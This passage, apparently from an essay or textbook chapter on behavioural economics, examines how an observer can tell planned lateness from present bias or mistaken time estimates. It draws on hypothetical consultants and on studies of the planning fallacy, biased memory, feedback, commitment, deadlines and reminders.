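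She might instead try to repair the damage, for example by spending a weekend helping the client prepare for a meeting he now has to hold without the report. This is good evidence that she minds having let him down, but weaker evidence that she had meant to be on time, because someone like Ruth may have decided in advance to be late and make it up to him afterwards.

Finishing the report without pay, after the client has stopped waiting for it, is the best sign that she values the work itself. But she might instead do it to have something to show future clients, or because she doesn't want to waste the days she has already put in.

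None of these signs shows why Ana was late. If the client gives her a second chance with a new report, she will allow twelve days for it. A naive procrastinator may pay just as much for a second chance and be just as sincere, then put off the work again. The procrastinator may also offer less than the chance is worth to her, because she pays now and benefits later. With a β of 0.7, she will pay at most 70 units today for a later benefit that she would value at 100 from a distance. People can also pay to bind their own later choices, and experimenters have measured this directly.

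A missing payment proves little, because some people can't afford one and some chances are gone for good.

### Whose verdict counts?

Suppose Marta has delivered twelve reports late. After each one she says, apparently sincerely, that she should have started earlier, but she starts the next one just as late. Whether her lateness comes from a bias or a preference depends partly on what she means when she says this.

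According to one proposal, a tendency counts as a bias only if the person herself agrees, at some level, that it is one. An observer starts with what her behaviour suggests she wants, then removes the influences she disowns. This relies on her preferences about her own preferences and decisions, such as wishing not to be someone who puts things off. These preferences can also conflict. Marta may dislike her delays but like being spontaneous, and then she needs a further preference to settle how much spontaneity she would give up. If she disowns her delays on reflection, the proposal counts them as a bias and punctuality as something she values.

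The opposing view is that people's actions are better evidence of their preferences than their words. On this view, Marta has had twelve chances to start earlier and taken none, so she evidently prefers her present habits. Her regret would then be either a ritual or a wish to be punctual without having to start earlier.

This reasoning assumes that she knew she had to start earlier. If she expected each report to take six days, she chose to be on time all twelve times and failed each time. The reasoning also treats her unchanged behaviour as evidence against a bias, but present bias would produce the same behaviour. In Fischer's model, a present-biased worker who foresees her own behaviour would act the same way if she had it all to do over again. Her actions also conflict with one another. If Marta blocks out Monday for writing and then spends it on something else, she has done both, and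 the rule that actions outrank words doesn't settle which action to believe.

The endorsement test also has problems. Marta condemns her delays after the deadline, when her free days are gone and the client is upset. On the morning when she puts the work off, she may just as sincerely think that a day outdoors is the better choice, and anyone using the test needs a reason to prefer one judgment to the other. Her answer may also depend on how the question is worded. People can also disown too much. For example, someone brought up to feel guilty about resting might call every free afternoon a weakness, even if the rest does her good.

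To settle part of this, someone could ask Marta between reports whether she would give up a week of evenings with her children to start a week earlier. If she says she would rather keep the evenings, her regret was only a wish that the report had needed less time, and on either view she gives punctuality a low priority. If she says she would give them up, the two views still conflict, and her regret deserves more weight than her record alone would suggest. It would deserve less if the client then offered to hold her to an earlier start, she stood to lose only those evenings, and she refused.

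## What does a repeated pattern of lateness show?

One could argue that Marta's twelve late reports show a preference rather than mistaken estimates. Anyone can misjudge how long one report will take, but a person who expects each report to take six days, and always needs twelve days, should notice by the third or fourth report and start earlier. If she is still a week late with the twelfth, she presumably knows how long reports take and has decided that a week's delay suits her.

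The earlier model held the person's duration estimate fixed, so fifty identical late reports were no more informative than one. Without that assumption, a long record of lateness is evidence of a preference if mistaken estimates fade with experience and preferences don't.

This depends on people learning from their overruns, but they often don't. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than they expected. Yet in two of the studies that followed, students were on average 70 to 84 percent certain of finishing by the dates they gave, and fewer than half did.

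### Explaining away each overrun

In one of these studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 74 percent of their remarks concerned the future, almost all of them plans for getting the work done, and only 7 percent concerned their own past projects. They could remember overruns when asked. Each student then described a time they had missed their own forecast and a time a friend had missed one, and explained both. Four raters, using seven-point scales, judged the students' reasons for their own lateness to be more temporary than their reasons for a friend's (4.7 against 3.8) and more specific to that one project (4.2 against 3.6).

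In another study, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Those who finished later than they had predicted rated the cause as more temporary than those who finished on time (4.5 against 3.0). They weren't significantly more likely to blame other people or circumstances, so a student could accept that the delay was her own fault and still not expect it to happen again.

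Marta could reason in the same way without telling herself anything false. Her first report took twelve days because her daughter was ill, the second because the client changed the brief, and the third because her laptop broke. Each time she subtracts the six days lost to the unusual event and concludes that a report takes six, overlooking that something unusual happens every time.

Buehler and colleagues point out weaknesses in this evidence. The students in the first study chose which overrun to describe, and may have picked ones that really were exceptional. In the second, the students who finished on time may have led steadier lives, in which case they were right to give more lasting causes.

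Remembering the past was not enough to correct the forecasts. Before predicting, some of the students with the tutorial described how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, which was about a day before, and the experimenters told them to keep this in mind. They predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. Students who were not asked about the past did only slightly worse, predicting 5.5 days and taking 6.8. Forecasts were right on average only in a third group, who also had to describe how they might end up finishing the tutorial at their usual time. These students predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, but their typical error was as large as in the other groups because more of them were too pessimistic.

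A person's record can also mislead an observer. Buehler and colleagues asked other students to predict when members of the second group would finish. Those who saw a student's record predicted almost nine days, about two days too long, because the students finished this tutorial further ahead of the deadline than they said they usually did. Marta's last twelve reports were late, so a client can sensibly expect the next one to be late, but may overestimate the delay by relying on her record.

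### Misremembering how long things took

People can also fail to learn because they misremember how long tasks took. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed in 2005 that people underestimate how long future tasks will take because they remember past ones as shorter than they were. If so, a planner may carefully consult her experience and still underestimate.

Griffin and Buehler objected that their account made no prediction in many of the cases where the memory account seemed to predict better. Roy and colleagues replied that they had not meant that only one theory could be right. They argued that the two accounts can coexist, but that neglect of past experience can't be the whole explanation if the neglected memories are themselves biased.

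In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks lasting between one and fifteen minutes. People tended to overestimate how long tasks under two minutes took and underestimate longer ones, whether they were remembering or predicting. This would be expected if predictions draw on memory, although some other bias in judging durations could affect both kinds of estimate.

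Biased memory can make persistent errors look like preferences. Suppose Olga's reports take twelve days, but she always remembers them as having taken eight. After each report she moves her estimate d̂ part of the way towards the duration r that she remembers:

new d̂ = old d̂ + w(r − old d̂)

If she starts with an estimate of six days and w is one half, her later estimates are 7, 7.5 and 7.75 days. They approach eight and never reach the twelve days the work takes. If she always means to be on time, her lateness falls from six days to five, then 4.5, and settles at about four. She has finished learning by then, but her estimate is still about four days too short. A client who saw her lateness stop falling might think that she planned the remaining four days.

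Even frequent, accurate feedback with money at stake may not prevent this. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (2022), Huffman, Raymond and Shvets studied managers who competed repeatedly for large bonuses and learned after each round how they ranked. The managers still predicted better results than they achieved. They also remembered their past results as better than they were, and the same people tended to make both errors. The managers were judging their rank rather than how long their work took, but Cordes and colleagues' participants similarly forgot bad news about their workload more readily than good news.

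### Doing the work without noticing the time

A trial with software developers suggests that people can misjudge time even on work they have just done. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to shorten their work by 24 percent, and afterwards believed they had shortened it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with the tools.

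For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, this means a typical developer took about 119 minutes and believed she had saved 20. After about fifteen tasks each, the developers' beliefs had moved only four percentage points towards the truth. But they had to compare the time they spent with the time the same task would have taken without AI, which nobody could observe. They may have known how long the work took and misjudged how long it would have taken without help.

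The slowdown is out of date. In February 2026 METR reported that in a later round of the experiment, returning developers were an estimated 18 percent faster with AI and newly recruited ones 4 percent faster. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought they probably understated the benefit, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The first trial's finding about perception still holds, because its developers were wrong about the tools they had at the time.

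The argument about Marta therefore lacks the premise that she has learned how long a report takes. Her twelve late reports show only that she has had the chance to learn it. If she is a naive procrastinator, she may explain away each broken resolution in the same way ("I was tired that week"). To tell a mistaken estimate from a preference, an observer needs a record in which something varies.

### Comparing short and long tasks

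One useful source of variation is the length of the task. Suppose that Marta underestimates every report by the same fraction e, so that the error d − d̂ in the earlier model equals e × d. Her lateness is then

L = b/c + e × d

Her planned lateness, b/c, doesn't depend on the length of the report, but her error does. Suppose she is four days late with a report that takes four days and eight days late with one that takes twelve. The eight extra days of work added four days of lateness, so e is one half. Her error accounts for two of the four late days on the short report and six of the eight on the long one, and she planned to be two days late with both.

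The observer can therefore use two reports of different lengths to distinguish Marta's planned lateness from her error, which he couldn't do with even fifty identical reports. But this requires fairly strong assumptions. He has to know how much work each report took, and Marta must mind lateness equally for both and find her other activities equally attractive in both cases. If the long reports are also duller, her planned lateness may grow with length too, and he will mistake some of it for error.

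The assumption that errors grow with task length has some support. Roy and Christenfeld found underestimates only for longer tasks, and in the software projects that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed, large jobs overran but small ones did not. But neither finding shows that the error is a constant fraction of the task's length. If Marta instead leaves the same three days of revisions out of every estimate, her record will look the same as if she had planned to be three days late each time.

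### Late with some things or with everything

An observer can also compare different kinds of task. Suppose Marta is late with reports but sends her invoices on the day they fall due. This rules out a general inability to meet deadlines. It doesn't show that she cares less about reports, because an invoice takes ten minutes and leaves little room for a planning error. A better comparison would be a job that takes about as long as a report and can go wrong in as many ways, such as planning an exhibition for a local museum. If her exhibitions always open on time, low priority and a dislike of writing reports both become more likely explanations for the lateness.

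If Marta is late with everything, including reports, exhibitions, holidays and her own birthday dinner, low priority becomes a less plausible explanation. A person who neglects one thing because it matters less to her should be giving the time to something else, as Ruth did with her free days, but there is no obvious activity that Marta is putting first. She is more likely to be misjudging time generally, taking on too much, or putting off whatever requires effort today. She might still be putting unplanned leisure first, which has no deadlines to miss.

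Present bias in its simplest form applies to all effort alike, so it doesn't easily explain why a person puts off one task and not another that takes just as much effort. *A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* similarly argues that discounting models in general capture the impulsive side of procrastination but have difficulty explaining which tasks people put off, why doing so often feels bad, and when people finally begin. Marta might avoid reports because she is afraid of finding out that she writes badly, in which case her delay could mean she cares a great deal about them.

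### Putting off a free cake

When a person is late with something they plainly enjoy, it is hard to attribute the lateness to dislike of the task. Shu and Gneezy studied this in *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences* (2010) by giving people gift certificates for cake and a drink at a pastry shop, some valid for three weeks and others for two months.

| Certificate valid for | Expected to use it | Used it |
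|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 50% | 31% |
| Two months | 68% | 6% |

People with more time were more confident that they would go, but much less likely to do so. Shu and Gneezy assigned the certificates at random, so the two groups should have liked cake about equally. A difference in preferences therefore can't account for the gap. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The option value of waiting doesn't explain the gap either. Someone whose two-month certificate has three weeks left is in the same position as someone who has just received a three-week one, and she has already had about five extra weeks to use it. If she were only waiting for a convenient day, she should be at least as likely as the three-week holder to use her certificate in the end, provided her final weeks were no busier. Present bias also explains the gap poorly, because people enjoy the cake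 on the same day they walk to the shop.

Shu and Gneezy argue that a distant deadline makes it seem safe to wait because people expect to have more free time later, as Lynch and Zauberman found. Forgetting could have the same effect, since a certificate is more likely to get lost in a drawer over two months than over three weeks. Either way, letting the certificate expire is poor evidence that a person didn't want the cake. If Marta also lets concert vouchers expire and misses exhibitions she was looking forward to, her client has less reason to think her late reports show indifference.

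### When someone starts keeping records

A change in the pattern after a person starts logging her working hours is more informative than the pattern itself. With a log, Olga would plan for twelve days and deliver on time. Someone like Ruth, who plans her delay, would learn nothing new from the log.

In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld told students how long their earlier work had actually taken before the students predicted how long a similar task would take. The students' predictions became more accurate. The tasks were counting sheets of paper and writing an essay. More accurate predictions don't guarantee that people will start earlier.

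If Olga's lateness does shrink, the log may have helped in some way other than correcting her estimates. Writing down her hours every evening might remind her of the report or make her ashamed of an empty page. The client can check her estimates as well as her delivery dates. If she now allows twelve days where she used to allow eight, the records have corrected a mistake. If her estimate was twelve all along, they must have helped in another way.

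### Seven hours of research in a semester

When a task is made up of many short sessions, their dates can show a pattern before the deadline. In *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, Zhang and Ma (2024) studied students in an introductory psychology course at New York University who each had to take part in seven hours of research studies during a 109-day semester. Most studies lasted half an hour or an hour, there were enough for everyone, and students earned nothing extra by finishing early. The university's booking system recorded the date of every session.

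Such records can distinguish students who finish on the same day but work very differently. Suppose one student works an hour on each of days 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, while another does all seven hours on days 79 and 80. Zhang and Ma averaged the dates on which a student completed each half-hour of work. That average would be day 50 for the first student and about day 79 or 80 for the second.

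Two weeks after the semester, 194 of the students took part in an online study. To measure their impatience, Zhang and Ma had them choose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums up to 180 days later, with one choice paid out for real. The main analysis covers 84 students, leaving out those who didn't do exactly the required amount of work and those whose answers about money were unusable.

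Students who discounted later money more steeply tended to do their research hours later in the semester. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in impatience account for about 8 percent of the variation in timing. The correlation with the day students finished was 0.21, which could be due to chance. Zhang and Ma found no link between timing and willingness to take risks, although students agreed that leaving the work until the end increased the risk of not finishing it.

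The students knew how they had behaved. Their ratings of their own procrastination in this task correlated at 0.68 with the task's actual timing. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so they may not have foreseen the delay.

Zhang and Ma mention that a single misjudgement of time could produce both the late work and the apparent impatience, so the link between them may not be evidence for a preference. Some people may perceive any stretch of time as longer than others do. They would put off the research because the semester seemed to have plenty of time left, and they would take the smaller sum of money because the wait for the larger one seemed long.

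Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022), in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, got a different result when they measured impatience about effort separately. People who gave much less weight to future effort than to present effort were more likely to postpone tasks in the laboratory and slower to send back administrative forms from home. How steeply people discounted rewards made no significant difference. Zhang and Ma measured only how students discounted money, so their study can't show whether discounting effort mattered more.

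### Three ways to produce the same curves

Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, reanalyzed the semester data, excluding only the students who hadn't completed the seven hours. They sorted the remaining 173 into eight groups by how their work progressed over the semester. Students in three groups finished early, and those in two worked steadily. Of the other three groups, one worked at the beginning and the end, one did most of the work at some point in between, and one left it until close to the deadline.

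Chebolu and Dayan then simulated a student who decides each week how many half-hour units to attempt. She needs 14 and can do up to 22. Each unit takes effort and uses time she could have spent on something else. Her efficacy is the chance that she completes any given unit she attempts. They added some randomness to her choices and compared three mechanisms that might make her delay.

The first is ordinary impatience when the credit comes at the end of the semester. In their standard settings, each unit of work carries a burden of 0.4, made up of 0.3 for effort and 0.1 for lost leisure. If the student discounts everything by 10 percent a week, putting a unit off from the first week to the last reduces that burden, as she sees it at the start, to about 0.08. The reward comes at the end either way, so she plans to work late and keeps to her plan. Without discounting, she finishes as early as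 her efficacy allows. If a heavy week is disproportionately tiring, she spreads the work out.

This simulation also included an impatient student who underrates her efficacy. She expects the work to take longer than it will, so she starts sooner than she would with an accurate estimate and does most of it around the middle of the semester. Chebolu and Dayan didn't simulate the opposite error, which is closer to the planning fallacy, but by the same reasoning, a student who overrates her efficacy would start too late.

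In the second mechanism, the student discounts future effort more steeply than future rewards. Chebolu and Dayan set the weekly discount factors at 0.5 for effort and 0.9 for rewards, made the rewards smaller, and gave them to her as soon as she had done 14 units. At the beginning of the semester, her best plan is to start two weeks later. When that week comes, her best plan is to wait another two weeks, and so on until the deadline is close. Unlike the impatient student, she keeps breaking her own plans. She doesn't do this when the rewards are larger.

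The third mechanism is waiting for something interesting. Each week, there is a 5 percent chance that appealing studies will appear, which give the simulated student an extra reward as she takes part. If she doesn't discount the future at all and the extra reward is large, she waits for them, and if they never come, she does dull studies near the deadline. If the appealing studies disappear quickly, she works in bursts.

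| Students' progress | Impatience | Effort discounted more steeply | Waiting for interesting studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Yes, without discounting | Yes, if the difference is small or absent | Yes, if the extra reward is small |
| Steady | Yes, if heavy weeks are very tiring | One of the two groups | No |
| Beginning and end | Partly | Yes | Yes, if interesting studies are brief |
| Mostly in between | Yes, if she underrates her efficacy | Yes | Yes |
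| Close to the deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three mechanisms can lead a student to leave everything until the end. This fits Heidhues and Strack's theorem that even complete timing data do not determine time preferences. Impatience causes the delay in the first mechanism but prevents it in the third, where a student who discounts by 10 percent a week takes the dull studies at once because the interesting ones are too uncertain and far off. Chebolu and Dayan suggest that this may be why some of the students who delayed were patient about money.

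They compared the simulated and actual curves by eye and did not fit the models to individual students, so the table shows which explanations are possible but not how common each one is. The models also have several adjustable settings, so it is unsurprising that each mechanism can reproduce a variety of curves.

The students' comments distinguish the explanations better than their curves do. Some said they had delayed because they expected to finish quickly, which is a duration estimate. Others had waited for studies that interested them, and others said the consequences had seemed too distant to motivate them early on. Chebolu and Dayan also suggest changing the task. Immediate rewards should remove the delays caused by ordinary impatience, and making every study equally dull would remove the reason to wait for a more interesting one. If students still delayed, larger rewards could show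 whether they were discounting effort too steeply, because in the model that kind of delay disappears when the rewards are large enough.

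## How do people respond to feedback, reminders and higher stakes?

Chebolu and Dayan suggest changes that each alter one possible cause of a delay and leave the others alone, to test whether the delay changes. Correct information about how long a job takes should help someone who misjudged it. A reminder should help someone who forgot the job, and a larger penalty should shorten a planned delay.

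Suppose the client writes to the consultant on day 21 to ask about the report. If the consultant set the draft aside on day 18 and forgot it, she now does the last day's work and delivers on day 22, five days earlier than she would have without the message. A reminder alone wouldn't speed up Ana, who is in the middle of writing, or Ruth, who is on schedule. But the consultant may also take the message as a sign that the client is losing patience. That would raise the stakes, and Ruth might then hurry.

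### Two reasons to do less than planned

Breig and colleagues designed an experiment to separate two sources of delay by telling people about their own past behaviour. It builds on their model from the car breakdown example, in which each day's burden grows with the square of its workload. Suppose Vera and Sofia each have ten tasks, and on Monday morning both plan to do five that evening and five on Wednesday. That evening, both prefer to do four and leave six for Wednesday.

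Vera has no present bias, but chores take up as much of her evenings as two tasks would, and she never expects them. On Monday she does four tasks and leaves six for Wednesday, when she expects to have no chores. Four tasks plus the chores are as much work as those six tasks. Sofia has no chores, but she has a present bias that she doesn't foresee, with a β of two thirds, so six tasks on Wednesday seem as burdensome to her as four tasks now.

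A week later, each learns that she did four tasks after planning five. Vera may conclude that her Mondays are busy, and then she plans four tasks and does four. Or she may conclude that all her evenings are busy, so waiting won't help, and then she plans five and does five. Either way, she stops deferring. Sofia learns that she is present-biased, but on Monday evening she still gives that evening's effort extra weight, so she does four tasks again.

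In the earlier example, foreseeing her bias made the consultant finish her checking sooner, because she could otherwise have put it off day after day. Sofia can defer tasks only once and must do the rest on Wednesday, so her beliefs about her future behaviour don't affect what she does on Monday evening.

They do affect what she wants on Monday morning. Five tasks each evening would then be a burden of 25 + 25 = 50, while four on the first and six on the second would be 16 + 36 = 52. Once she knows that she will otherwise do four, she would accept about a tenth of a task more each evening to guarantee that she keeps to her plan. This is her commitment demand, the amount a person will give up to bind their later choices. It was zero before she knew about her bias.

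The model does not clearly predict whether Vera would want to bind herself in advance. If she has chores only on Mondays, having to do five tasks that evening would leave her worse off than doing four then and six at another time.

Breig and colleagues could therefore look for two responses to the same information. If people deferred less, that would suggest they had been too optimistic about their free time, while more demand for commitment would suggest present bias.

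### Telling people what they did last week

Breig and colleagues recruited 274 undergraduates, 209 of whom completed every part on time. Each task was to move 19 on-screen sliders to given numbers. On Monday morning, participants chose how to divide ten tasks between that evening and Wednesday evening. On Monday evening, just before starting, they made the choice again. A random draw decided which division counted. The morning's division had a one in five chance of counting, or four in five if the participant had chosen to commit.

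Everyone also had to do some compulsory tasks each evening, normally ten. Participants said whether they would commit if doing so changed that number by various amounts. Some offers reduced the compulsory work of anyone who committed, so turning them down showed how much extra work a person would accept to stay flexible.

Participants did this in two consecutive weeks. At the start of the second week, 109 of the 209, chosen at random, saw a short message about their previous week. It showed whether they had moved any tasks on Monday evening, and their average planned and actual bedtimes. They then had to explain in writing why someone's choices and predictions might change during the day. The wording was neutral and did not mention commitment.

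| Effect of each task deferred in week 1 | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| On tasks deferred in week 2, without the message | +0.33 | 0.14 |
| Change in that effect with the message | −0.41 | 0.20 |
| On the rise in commitment demand, with the message | +0.44 | 0.16 |

Without the message, someone who had deferred three tasks in the first week deferred about one more task in the second week than someone who had kept to her plan. With the message, this link nearly disappeared. Sofia's kind of delay can't explain that, because information about herself shouldn't change how much she defers. But the model does predict the rise in commitment demand for her. The rise was also larger among people who had denied being procrastinators and then deferred tasks (0.79 per task), presumably because they had more to learn about themselves.

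Much of the fall in deferral came from people planning less, not working more. For each task deferred in the first week, the message lowered the number of tasks people planned for the second Monday by 0.29 and raised the number they were willing to do that evening by 0.13. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero. If they are about right, roughly 70 percent of the change came from planning less, as when Vera decides that her Mondays are busy. A client who gave a consultant this kind of feedback might get a more realistic delivery date without getting the work any sooner.

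The message may also have affected when participants went to bed, even though nobody was paying them for that. In the first week they went to bed 38 minutes later than planned on average. The message lowered the chance of going to bed later than forecast by 13 percentage points, from a typical 62 percent, although this estimate is also imprecise.

The experiment provides little evidence about duration estimates. Participants had tried five sample tasks beforehand, and a task typically took 80 seconds, so they had little room to misjudge how long the work would take. Breig and colleagues had in mind Emma's mistake of being too hopeful about how free tomorrow would be, rather than Ana's.

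### How firm are the results?

Only about 15 percent of participants (some 31 people) deferred tasks in the first week. About as many did more on Monday than they had planned, and the analysis counts them as having deferred a negative number of tasks. The estimate of −0.41 therefore draws on both groups, and it would also be negative if the message mainly stopped the second group from working ahead.

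Breig and colleagues considered whether participants were trying to please them. They reasoned that any such pressure should be stronger when the message also showed a late bedtime, but accounting for this made little difference. If participants had wanted to look consistent, the message might have made them more likely to keep exactly to their plans, but it did not. Participants could still have reacted to receiving a message about their behaviour, whatever its content, though Breig and colleagues think this unlikely.

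The equation used to estimate commitment demand has no separate term for the tasks that people deferred in the first week. The estimate therefore relies on the assumption that, without the message, the commitment demand of people who had deferred tasks would have changed by the same amount as everyone else's. If their demand would have risen anyway, some of the 0.44 is not due to the message.

Breig and colleagues also classified individuals. They matched each person who had seen the message and changed her plan in the first week with one similar person who had not seen it. They classified her behaviour as belief-based if her deferral fell by more than her match's, and as discounting-based if her commitment demand rose by more than her match's.

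| Classification | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-based | 39% | 13 |
| Discounting-based | 25% | 8 |
| Both | 21% | 7 |
| Neither | 15% | 5 |

The percentages are less reliable than they seem. If about 30 percent of the 109 people who saw the message had changed their plans, the classification covers only about 33 people, half of whom had worked ahead instead of deferring. If the message had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, each row would contain about eight people, and a sample of 33 is too small to distinguish the published shares from that result. Another statistical method, in the study's appendix, sorted all the participants into quite different groups. About 10 percent belonged to a group in which the message clearly raised commitment demand, and 42 percent to one in which it was associated with more deferral.

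The experiment may also understate present bias, because no participant's choice was certain to take effect. Reddinger (2025) found far more present bias when a choice was certain to take effect.

The experiment does not test the effect of low priority. Participants received most of their $40 only if they completed all the tasks and surveys on time, so they could choose when to work but not whether to. The main analysis excludes 39 people who missed a deadline and finished late, and 26 who dropped out. Including the late finishers hardly changes the results, but the experiment was not designed to show why they were late.

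*Why Do People Change Their Work Plans?* (Breig, Gibson and Shrader, 2023) proposes a larger study by the same researchers that would address some of these problems. They planned to recruit at least 1,000 people and have them compete in a quiz whose winners would get easier tasks. Some participants would then learn how they had done against two other people, which would give them information about the work ahead. Others would learn how their own choices had shifted between sessions. The message in the earlier study had left people to work out for themselves whether they had been too busy or too weak-willed.

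People may not draw the right conclusion from their own record. McGranaghan, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), in *Forward and Backward Naivete in Unpleasant Tasks*, registered an experiment on whether people recognize how present bias affected what they have already done. If they don't, Sofia might read that she did four tasks instead of five and blame a busy Monday. She would then plan four tasks the next week, and her deferral would fall just as Vera's did.

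### Paying to be bound

Economists often treat demand for commitment as the clearest sign of present bias, because someone who expects to want the same thing tomorrow has no reason to restrict herself. But looking for this sign can easily miss present bias, since a fully naive person sees no need for commitment and an optimist like Vera may not want it. Breig and colleagues suggest that this is one reason so few people in experiments pay for commitment.

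When people do give something up to commit or to stay flexible, the reason isn't always clear. In the first week of the experiment by Breig and colleagues, 28 percent of participants were willing to do at least one extra task each evening to commit, but 22 percent were willing to do the same to stay flexible. These shares are higher than in an earlier experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, in which 9 percent would pay 25 cents to commit and 10 percent would pay as much for flexibility. Breig and colleagues estimate that one of their tasks was worth 22 to 29 cents of a participant's time, so the amounts were similar. People may be more willing to do extra work than to pay money.

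Present bias doesn't explain the 28 percent well, at least in the model. Someone with ten compulsory tasks each evening who is certain to put off all ten of the tasks she can move would do 10 on Monday and 20 on Wednesday, for a burden of 100 + 400 = 500. If she commits to an even split and does one extra task each evening, she does 16 on both, for a burden of 256 + 256 = 512, so even she should refuse to commit. Some who accepted may find uneven evenings much worse than the model assumes, and others may not have thought through the list of prices.

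This makes it hard for a client to interpret a consultant's offer to forfeit part of her fee for each day she is late. She may be guarding against her own procrastination. She may also be confident that she'll finish on time and so expect to lose nothing, or she may want to impress the client.

### Earlier deadlines

An intermediate deadline gives a person a reason to act sooner. If they have no present bias and judge the work correctly, the deadline only removes days on which the task might have been easier. If deadlines help people finish, that would suggest many of them had been delaying against their own wishes.

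For years the best-known evidence that deadlines help was *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002), in which Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that people will set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them. In their second study, people proofread texts and did best when the experimenters set evenly spaced deadlines, one for each text. They did less well when they chose their own deadlines or had a single deadline at the end.

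This result no longer deserves any weight. When Hyndman and Bisin repeated the second study for *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, changing the deadlines made almost no difference to any of the three measures of performance, and results under evenly spaced deadlines were not notably different from the others. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this as the only attempt, in its entry *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*. In August 2026, Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" in the original data and wrote that the questions about them could not be settled from the surviving records (*An Update*, 2026). Later that month, Uri, Joe and Leif published what they called evidence of fraud in the study on their blog, Data Colada (*Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, 2026). Wertenbroch has published a response.

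Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, ran an experiment with students at New York University. Students had to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words, finishing each list within two hours of opening it. Some had a week to do one list for $20, and others had two weeks to do up to three lists for $15 each. Anyone who missed a deadline lost the payment for that list.

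Many students wanted deadlines. Given the choice, 31 percent of those with one list set themselves a deadline before the end of the week. Among those with three lists, between a third and three fifths did so for the first list, depending on the session. But the deadlines did not lead them to finish more.

| Deadlines before the final one | Tasks completed, one list | Tasks completed, three lists |
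|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| Evenly spaced, set by the experimenters | not tested | 40.6% |
| Chosen by the student | 57.1% | 36.8% |

The difference in the one-list column could be due to chance. In the other column, students who could choose their own deadlines did significantly worse than those who had none. Bisin and Hyndman also describe an experiment by Burger and colleagues in which students had to study for 75 hours over five weeks. Weekly targets did not help more of them finish.

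At the start, the students with three lists thought it 83 to 90 percent likely that they would complete all three, but fewer than two in five completed the third. Mistakes were a large part of the reason. The software rejected any list that contained an error and did not show where the error was. Fewer than two in five of the students who tried succeeded at their first attempt, and about 62 percent of those who failed never tried again. Among students who gave up on the first list, 92 percent did not attempt the second, while 80 percent of those who finished the first also finished the second.

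A student who left $45 unclaimed probably underestimated how hard the task was and, like Nora with her translation, stopped when she found out. An observer who knew only that she hadn't claimed the money might think she didn't want it. A deadline makes that kind of error more serious. Students who started a few hours before a deadline had less than a 50 percent chance of finishing, while those who started at least a week before had a chance of 70 percent or more. Some of that gap may reflect differences between early and late starters, but a student with days to spare also has time to try again.

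Setting a deadline was also an uncertain sign of present bias. Students who set one rated themselves as less conscientious, which is consistent with present bias, but they also had more small assignments due (4.2 against 2.7) and spent more hours socializing. They may have wanted to fit the lists around a busy schedule. Bisin and Hyndman used these survey answers to predict which students in the other groups would have set deadlines, and labelled those students present-biased. The labelled students finished later than the rest when they had one list, but not when they had three. Bisin and Hyndman attribute the three-list result to self-control that repeated tasks bring out. An equally simple explanation is that the label measures something other than present bias.

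### Reminders

If a reminder makes someone finish, she must have wanted to finish enough to do the work once she thought of it. If she read the reminder and it had no effect, forgetting was probably not the main problem.

Heffetz and colleagues recommended looking at shifts in the date of a reminder letter, and had already used them to study New York parking tickets. On average, drivers responded strongly to the letters. Those who had been least likely to respond to tickets in the first place reacted least, even though they incurred large late penalties. They did react strongly to financial incentives, so neither forgetting nor indifference to money is likely to explain their behavior on its own. Some of them may have been short of cash, and a letter would not help with that.

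Forgetting and procrastination also make each other worse. Ericson (2014), in *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination*, models people who are prone to both and finds that present bias, by leading people to delay, makes a poor memory more harmful. Someone who does a task on the first day has no time to forget it. So even when a reminder gets a task done, present bias may have caused the original delay.

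A reminder that a person expects can even prolong the delay. Suppose the finished report will later bring the naive consultant 30 units, the checking takes 10 units of effort, and each day of delay loses 2 units. With a β of 0.7, doing the checking today is worth 0.7 × 30 − 10 = 11 units to her, and doing it tomorrow seems worth 0.7 × (30 − 10 − 2) = 12.6. If she were sure of remembering, she would wait. But if she thinks there is a one in five chance that she will forget the report for good, waiting is worth only 0.8 × 12.6, or about 10.1, and she does the checking today. If the client promises to remind her every morning, he removes that risk, and she waits. He learns more and does less harm with an unexpected reminder.

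Bisin and Hyndman mention a follow-up experiment in which many students turned down free reminders and set themselves binding deadlines instead. The students may have worried more about temptation than about forgetting. They may also have overrated their memories, so turning down reminders doesn't show that they would have remembered.

### Higher stakes

Raising the penalty for lateness is the most direct test of low priority, but only if the observer also asks for a forecast. In the earlier model, doubling the penalty for each late day reduced Ruth's lateness by 3.5 days but Ana's by only half a day. If the client announces the change before they begin, each person's forecast and start date move by the same number of days as their lateness falls.

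The start date is more useful than the delivery date here, because once Ana finds that she is badly behind, the higher penalty may make her work through the weekend and finish much sooner. If the client looked only at the delivery date, he might conclude that her lateness had been a choice, when the penalty had made her work harder to repair a mistake.

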